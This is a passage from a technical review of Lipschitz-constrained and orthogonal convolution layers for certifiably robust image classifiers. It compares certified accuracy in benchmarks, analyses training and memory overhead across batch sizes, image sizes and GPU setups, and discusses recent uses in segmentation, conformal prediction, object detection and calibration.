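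The tables have no error bars, and some entries suggest noise of a few tenths of a point or more. For example, AOL at size S scored 61.0% on CIFAR-10 after 10 hours and 60.8% after 24. CPL at size S scored 61.1% after both 2 and 10 hours, then 64.2% after 24. The gap of about five points between SOC and the lowest three layers is probably real, but the order of those three is not reliable.

BCOP's benchmark result depends on Li and colleagues' original implementation, and AOC has since removed most of that implementation's overhead. At size L, BCOP gained 1.8 points when its training time rose from 10 to 24 hours. If it ran as fast as AOL, it would complete about 3.5 times as many epochs in 24 hours. At the same rate of improvement, it would then reach about 64%, ahead of SLL and close to LOT but still behind CPL.

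SLL's scores may be slightly too high. Prach and colleagues built on the original SLL code and quote results published before SLL's guarantee was corrected. They also added a small constant to avoid division by zero. The correction made little difference at radius 36/255, so the effect on these scores is probably small.

The benchmark is also too old to include BRO, AOC or LipNeXt, and it uses no generated images. On each dataset, all networks have the same depth and differ only in width.

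Prach and colleagues recommend CPL as the best overall compromise, particularly for high-resolution images. They suggest SOC when there is plenty of computing power and no strict time limit in training or at inference, and AOL or BCOP when inference has to be fast. The case for CPL is strong, since it trained fastest at size M and came first or second on three of the four datasets. However, it needs some supervision, because runs that failed because of numerical errors had to be restarted with a different random seed. The case for SOC is weaker, since it gains 1.1 points over CPL on CIFAR-10 after 24 hours but needs 11 convolutions per layer at inference, compared with two for CPL.

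### A much smaller spread with generated images

Lai and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2025 with a stronger network. They took the LiResNet design with orthogonal dense layers, replaced only its convolutional layers, and trained every version with the same loss. They added 4 million generated images to CIFAR-10 and 1 million to CIFAR-100, and used three generated images for every real one in each batch. The table gives certified accuracy in percent. "Norm penalty" is LiResNet's own convolution, and "Cholesky" is a convolution with Cholesky orthogonalisation.

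| Convolution | Layers | Parameters | CIFAR-10, 36/255 | CIFAR-10, 108/255 | CIFAR-100, 36/255 | CIFAR-100, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRO | 12 | 68M | 78.3 | 54.5 | 49.1 | 27.2 |
| SOC | 12 | 83M | 78.2 | 54.1 | 48.9 | 27.8 |
| Norm penalty | 12 | 83M | 78.1 | 54.2 | 48.9 | 27.6 |
| Cayley | 6 | 68M | 77.7 | 54.3 | 48.7 | 27.5 |
| SLL | 12 | 83M | 76.8 | 53.3 | 47.6 | 27.0 |
| Cholesky | 6 | 68M | 76.6 | 53.3 | 47.4 | 26.9 |
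| LOT | 2 | 59M | 76.4 | 52.2 | 47.6 | 26.3 |

At radius 36/255, the CIFAR-10 scores range only from 76.4% to 78.3%. BRO leads the norm penalty by 0.2 points, or 20 of the 10,000 test images. At radius 108/255 on CIFAR-100, BRO scores lower than SOC, Cayley and the norm penalty. Lai and colleagues call BRO the best choice overall, but differences this small give little reason to prefer it to SOC or the norm penalty.

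Part of the agreement comes from the design of the experiment. A 3 × 3 convolution with 512 channels has 2.4 million weights, so twelve of them account for 28 million of the 83 million parameters. The other 55 million are in parts that all seven networks share, which limited how much the choice of convolution could affect the score.

The comparison also trains every version for the same number of epochs, though the Cayley, Cholesky and LOT versions had to use fewer layers to fit into memory. Lai and colleagues do not report how long each version took to train. With equal training time, the faster layers would have trained for more epochs, and the ranking could change. The comparison also omits CPL, AOL and BCOP, one of which did best overall in the earlier benchmark.

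Even so, the accuracies in the table make it hard to justify a layer that takes much more computation. The norm penalty, which takes little more computation than an ordinary convolution, scored within 0.2 points of the best layer in three of the four columns and 0.3 points below it in the fourth, CIFAR-10 at 108/255. SOC takes several times as much computation as the norm penalty for almost the same accuracy. SLL also takes more computation than the norm penalty, and its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 1.3 points lower. When scores are this close, training time or memory is usually the better reason to choose one layer over another.

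The amount of training data appears to matter more than the choice of layer. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, trained AOL and CPL networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, running more epochs on the smaller subsets to keep total computation constant. Each doubling of the data raised certified accuracy by about five percentage points, which is about the difference between the best and worst layers in the 24-hour benchmark. Running more epochs on the same data helped much less, and the gains levelled off.

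They also found that a dense AOL network could fit the CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly at radius 1, although it did much worse on test images. The layers are therefore expressive enough to fit the training data, but there are too few examples for them to generalise well. This would explain why designs with such different constraints get similar scores.

Generated images, a practical source of additional training examples, account for most of the rise in BRONet's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.6% to 78.3%. This rise is four times as large as the spread between the seven convolutions. When Prach and Lampert increased the number of generated images towards one million without enlarging their 1-Lipschitz networks, the improvements eventually shrank. GPU hours saved by a faster layer are therefore probably best used to train a larger network on more images.

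## How batch size and image size change the overhead

The equal-time benchmark used mostly small images in batches of 256, and other batch or image sizes can change which layer trains fastest. A larger batch reduces the overhead per image only for computation on the weights. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* measures the overhead on full-size images, and several papers on recent applications report their own overhead.

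### A ResNet-34 at 224 × 224 pixels

In a ResNet-34, Boissin and colleagues replaced each block that shrinks the image with a single strided convolution. They then swapped in different constrained layers and averaged the time per batch over 100 batches. BCOP and AOC ran the same number of Björck–Bowie steps, while SOC and Cayley kept their default settings. The standard network used circular padding so that padding would not count as overhead. The table gives results at batch size 128, with ratios to the standard network in brackets.

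| | Training time | Training memory | Inference time | Inference memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 137 ms | 4.7 GB | 50 ms | 1.4 GB |
| AOC | 239 ms (1.75) | 5.3 GB (1.15) | 53 ms (1.06) | 1.4 GB (1.02) |
| BCOP | 389 ms (2.85) | 8.6 GB (1.84) | 62 ms (1.25) | 1.5 GB (1.06) |
| Cayley | 584 ms (4.27) | 19.0 GB (4.07) | 247 ms (4.94) | 2.0 GB (1.45) |
| SOC | 664 ms (4.86) | 12.8 GB (2.73) | 429 ms (8.55) | 1.8 GB (1.30) |

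The test doubled the batch size until memory ran out, so Cayley and SOC have no results above 128. The paper does not name the GPU, but the memory figures are consistent with a 24 GB card such as the RTX 4090, which Boissin and colleagues used for their ImageNet training.

Larger batches would probably have reduced the overhead of SOC and Cayley only slightly. SOC does nearly all its extra work on the inputs, and that work grows with the batch. Cayley added 197 ms to the forward pass at inference, and if that test used cached matrices, all of that time was spent on the inputs. A backward pass usually takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so work on the inputs alone could explain the 447 ms that Cayley added in training.

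### Fixed and growing overhead

For AOC and BCOP, there are measurements at three batch sizes. Subtracting the standard network's time and memory shows how much each layer adds.

| Batch size | Standard, time | AOC adds | BCOP adds | AOC adds, memory | BCOP adds, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 137 ms | 102 ms | 252 ms | 0.6 GB | 3.9 GB |
| 256 | 284 ms | 70 ms | 340 ms | 0.7 GB | 4.8 GB |
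| 512 | 550 ms | 72 ms | 566 ms | 0.7 GB | 6.7 GB |

AOC adds roughly the same amount of time and memory at any batch size, so its time ratio falls from 1.75 to 1.25 and then 1.13 as the batch grows.

The drop from 102 to 70 ms is unexpected for a fixed cost. It possibly occurs because the CPU has to launch every GPU operation, and building orthogonal kernels takes many small ones. With large batches, the CPU can launch these operations in advance while the GPU is busy with long convolutions. With small batches, the GPU finishes each operation before the CPU has launched the next one, and sits idle. If so, building AOC's kernels takes about 70 ms of GPU time, and a training step cannot take much less than 239 ms however small the batch is. At batch size 64, AOC would take about 3.5 times as long as the standard network, compared with twice as long if the overhead were a fixed 70 ms.

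BCOP's added time more than doubles from the smallest batch to the largest, so it cannot come only from operations on the weights, which take the same time at any batch size. A straight line through those two points gives a fixed time of about 150 ms plus 0.82 ms per image. The standard network takes about 1.08 ms per image, so the ratio of BCOP's time to the standard network's would level off near 1.76 as batches grow. BCOP also adds time at inference, from 12 ms at batch size 128 to 84 ms at 512, although inference should need no extra work once the kernels are cached.

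Emulated striding is the likely cause of this growth, though the paper does not explain it. Emulation gives each stride-2 convolution four times as many input channels, so BCOP takes four times as many MACs per image in those layers, whereas AOC builds strided kernels directly.

Emulation may not explain all of the overhead. If the first layer and the three later strided layers all use it, it adds about a quarter of the standard network's MACs, well below the 76% overhead in the timings. Rearranging the pixels also requires copying whole feature maps, which takes time but no MACs and may account for some of the difference. The fixed 150 ms presumably comes from BCOP's nested loops.

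### Larger images usually mean smaller batches

Image size affects weight-side computation differently across families. The table divides each design's weight-side MACs by $C$, the MACs of a standard convolution, and shows how this ratio changes when the image's height and width double. The BCOP entry assumes 3 × 3 kernels and 12 Björck–Bowie steps.

| | Weight-side MACs divided by $C$ | Same batch size | A quarter of the batch size |
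|---|---|---|---|
| AOL, SLL | $ck^2/(bs^2)$ | falls to a quarter | unchanged |
| BCOP | $7c/(bs^2)$ | falls to a quarter | unchanged |
| CPL | $2/b$ | unchanged | 4 times larger |
| Cayley | $c/(bk^2)$ | unchanged | 4 times larger |

AOC scales like BCOP, and LOT and BRO scale like Cayley. SOC does almost no computation on the weights, so its training ratio to a standard convolution stays near 5 at any image size.

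The last column is often the realistic one, because doubling the height and width quadruples the memory for activations, so a GPU that was already full can hold only a quarter as many images. For AOL and BCOP, the smaller batch cancels the benefit of the larger image, because their ratio depends on $bs^2$, the total number of positions in the batch. Cayley's ratio doesn't benefit from larger images, so the smaller batch makes it worse. In the early layer, going from 256 images of 16 × 16 positions to 64 images of 32 × 32 leaves AOL's overhead at 1.8%, while Cayley's weight-side work rises from 6% to 22% of $C$. CPL's ratio also quadruples, but only from 0.8% to 3%.

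Frequency-domain layers also need more memory for their weights as images grow. In the ResNet-34, the formula of $1.5s^2c^2$ complex values gives 154 MB for each convolution that keeps the image size unchanged, from those with 56 × 56 positions and 64 channels to those with 7 × 7 and 512. The 26 such convolutions would take 4.0 GB, which is more than a quarter of the memory that Cayley added, compared with about 72 MB for all the ordinary kernels in the network.

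The case against frequency-domain layers on large images rests more on their memory use, which forces smaller batches, than on the time their Fourier transforms take. Boissin and colleagues argue that these layers become too slow at 224 × 224 pixels because they must Fourier-transform every input. But a standard convolution also takes longer on a larger image, and the arithmetic of a Fourier transform grows only slightly faster, as $s^2\log s^2$ for an $s \times s$ image.

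The operation counts again underestimate the time spent building kernels. By BCOP's formula, construction should add 0.1% to the arithmetic of a convolution in the ResNet-34's first stage and 57% to one in its last, or 12% on average, at batch size 128. At that batch size, AOC took 75% longer than the standard network. Larger images reduce construction's share of the arithmetic, but they don't reduce the number of small operations.

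### Gradient accumulation and multiple GPUs

When a batch does not fit in memory, training code can use gradient accumulation, which splits the batch into micro-batches, adds up their gradients and updates the weights once at the end. The weights do not change between micro-batches, so the parameterisation needs to run only once and its output can be reused for all of them.

Ordinary implementations needlessly repeat the weight computation for each micro-batch. *LipSSD* describes the usual scheme, in which the layer maps its free parameters to constrained weights at every forward pass. Splitting a batch into four micro-batches therefore runs this mapping four times, and the relative overhead depends on the micro-batch size, not the full batch size.

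The backward pass through the parameterisation also needs to run only once. Write $g_j$ for the gradient of micro-batch $j$ with respect to the constrained weights, and $J$ for the matrix of derivatives of those weights with respect to the free parameters. Then

$$\sum_j J^\top g_j = J^\top\sum_j g_j ,$$

so the code can add up the $g_j$ first and multiply by $J^\top$ at the end. In the ResNet-34, four micro-batches of 128 take 548 ms with standard layers. With AOC, they take 956 ms if every micro-batch rebuilds the kernels, but only about 650 ms if the first one builds them for all four. The ratio falls from 1.75 to 1.19. LipNeXt gets this saving automatically because its optimiser enforces the constraint, and the optimiser runs only once per update.

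Training on several GPUs raises a similar problem. Usually, every GPU holds a copy of the network and processes part of the batch. If each GPU also builds its own kernels, the overhead depends on the number of images per GPU. Splitting a batch of 512 over four GPUs cuts the standard network's step from 550 to 137 ms, a fourfold speed-up before counting communication time. With AOC, the step falls from 622 to 239 ms, only a 2.6-fold speed-up.

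Massena and colleagues suggest running the parameterisation on a single GPU. This avoids duplicate work, but the other GPUs cannot start their convolutions until the kernels arrive, so it may not shorten the step much. Dividing the layers among the GPUs should work better, since each would build a quarter of the kernels and send them to the others. For the ResNet-34, the GPUs would exchange 72 MB per update. Cayley's matrices would total about 1.3 GB, so exchanging them could be slow.

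### Layer choice in four recent applications

Researchers have recently used Lipschitz-constrained networks for image segmentation, conformal prediction, object detection and calibrated classification. The four papers discussed here mostly use libraries from DEEL, the project behind Orthogonium. This is weak evidence that DEEL's layers are the best choice, because all four papers also come from DEEL.

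#### Semantic segmentation

Massena and colleagues used AOC for semantic segmentation in a network modelled on DeepLabV3, which has many dilated convolutions. They chose AOC's parameterisation because it is efficient and allows tight certificates, and AOC also supports dilation directly. With 128 × 128 images, training took 2.36 times as long as with standard layers at batch size 30, but 1.09 times at batch size 100. They don't name the GPU used for this test.

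The constraint added 108 ms per step at the smaller batch size and 22 ms at the larger. If the overhead had stayed at 108 ms, the ratio at batch size 100 would have been 1.43. The decline is steeper than in the ResNet-34 but follows the same pattern, and time spent launching small operations could explain it here too.

The actual training runs used a batch size of only 8. On 128 × 128 images, each batch had about a quarter as many pixels as in the slower of the two tests, so the overhead was probably well above 2.36. The small batch size is less of a problem on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, because the images were 1024 × 1024, and eight of them contain five times as many pixels as 100 of the 128 × 128 images. The Cityscapes network had an additional stage with 512 channels, so its kernels took more computation to build, but the overhead may still have been small.

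Image size also affects certification in segmentation, where the network makes a prediction for every pixel but an attacker has one perturbation budget $\epsilon$ for the whole image. Massena and colleagues show that changing a set of pixels with certified radii $R_1, R_2, \ldots$ requires $\sum_i R_i^2\le\epsilon^2$. The worst case is therefore easy to find by sorting the radii and adding their squares, smallest first, until the next one would push the sum above $\epsilon^2$. For example, with $\epsilon=0.05$ and radii of 0.03, 0.04 and 0.1, an attacker could change at most the first two pixels.

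Prediction and certification together took about 0.1 seconds per Cityscapes image on an A100 GPU. At radius 0.1, the network certified 81.8% of pixels as correct. Randomized smoothing certified 83.1% but was around 600 times slower.

#### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. An attack can break this guarantee. In *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025) restore it by assuming that the attack has changed each label's score by as much as the Lipschitz bound allows. They used orthogonal layers from the AOC paper's library to balance performance against training overhead, and ran their experiments on a machine with two RTX 4090 GPUs.

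In a small test network with two convolutions and one dense layer, trained on random data in the shape of CIFAR images, the constraint added 20.3% to the training time at batch size 1,024 and 10.3% at 2,048. The overhead roughly halved when the batch size doubled, as expected if the constraint adds a fixed amount of time to each training step. If this pattern holds for smaller batches, the overhead would be about 81% at batch size 256, so the low figures depend on very large batches. A full-size network for Tiny ImageNet had an overhead of 9.6% at an unreported batch size. It used grouped convolutions, which greatly reduce the computation needed to build AOC's kernels.

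At inference, the method took 0.012 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 7.9 seconds for a competing method based on randomized smoothing with 1,024 samples. The faster method's prediction sets contained 111 labels on average, while the smoothing method returned all 1,000 labels, which is valid but uninformative.

#### Object detection

*LipSSD*, which uses RKO for all its constrained convolutions except the dilated one, takes about twice as long to train as the standard detector but no longer to run inference. The paper gives neither the batch size nor the hardware for this comparison. The factor of two also excludes pretraining. Detectors usually start from weights already trained on a larger dataset, but unconstrained weights are not compatible with an orthogonal network, so *LipSSD* has to be trained from scratch.

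RKO is simpler than AOC but takes more arithmetic per step. It orthogonalises a $c\times k^2c$ matrix, and each Björck–Bowie step takes $2k^2c^3$ MACs, or $18c^3$ for a 3 × 3 kernel. BCOP's five smaller matrices take $4c^3$ in total. With 300 × 300 images, the detector's 512-channel convolutions work on feature maps of 38 × 38 or 19 × 19 positions. Ten RKO steps on one of these kernels take as much arithmetic as convolving 7 images at the larger feature map or 28 at the smaller. With a moderate batch size, orthogonalisation alone could make training much slower. For two other datasets, the detector used 1024 × 1024 images, and the same ten steps take less arithmetic than convolving three images, even at the smaller feature map. The overhead there should be lower, but *LipSSD* gives a single overhead figure for all its experiments.

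#### Calibrated classifiers

*LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of training runs instead of the time per step. It studies calibration, which is how closely a network's confidence matches how often it is right. A 1-Lipschitz network trained with a standard loss tends to be underconfident because its scores cannot differ much. Researchers usually correct for this by trying several Lipschitz constants, or equivalent scalings of the loss, and each attempt requires a full training run.

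*LiST* adjusts the network's Lipschitz constant during a single run. After each epoch, it computes the factor $T$ by which the scores should be divided to match the accuracy on held-out images, then divides the constant by $T$. On CIFAR-10, starting values from 0.01 to 10 all led to nearly the same constant, about 35. The paper's fixed-constant alternatives needed eight separate runs, with constants from 1 to 128.

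The adjustment itself takes little computation. It holds out a tenth of the training images and runs one forward pass over them per epoch, which adds about 4% to the arithmetic of training on the rest. *LiST* then trains for another 100 epochs with the held-out images included. The extra epochs raised certified accuracy by only 0.3 to 0.6 points on the three datasets, so they seem easy to skip when time is short.

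The calibrated constant does not give the highest certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Chiron and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 34.5% at radius 36/255 with *LiST*'s default loss, compared with 62.1% for a network whose constant was fixed at 4. Adding a margin to the loss raised *LiST*'s certified accuracy to 63.1% and kept the network well calibrated. Anyone who wants large certified radii therefore still has to tune the margin, but no longer has to search for the Lipschitz constant.
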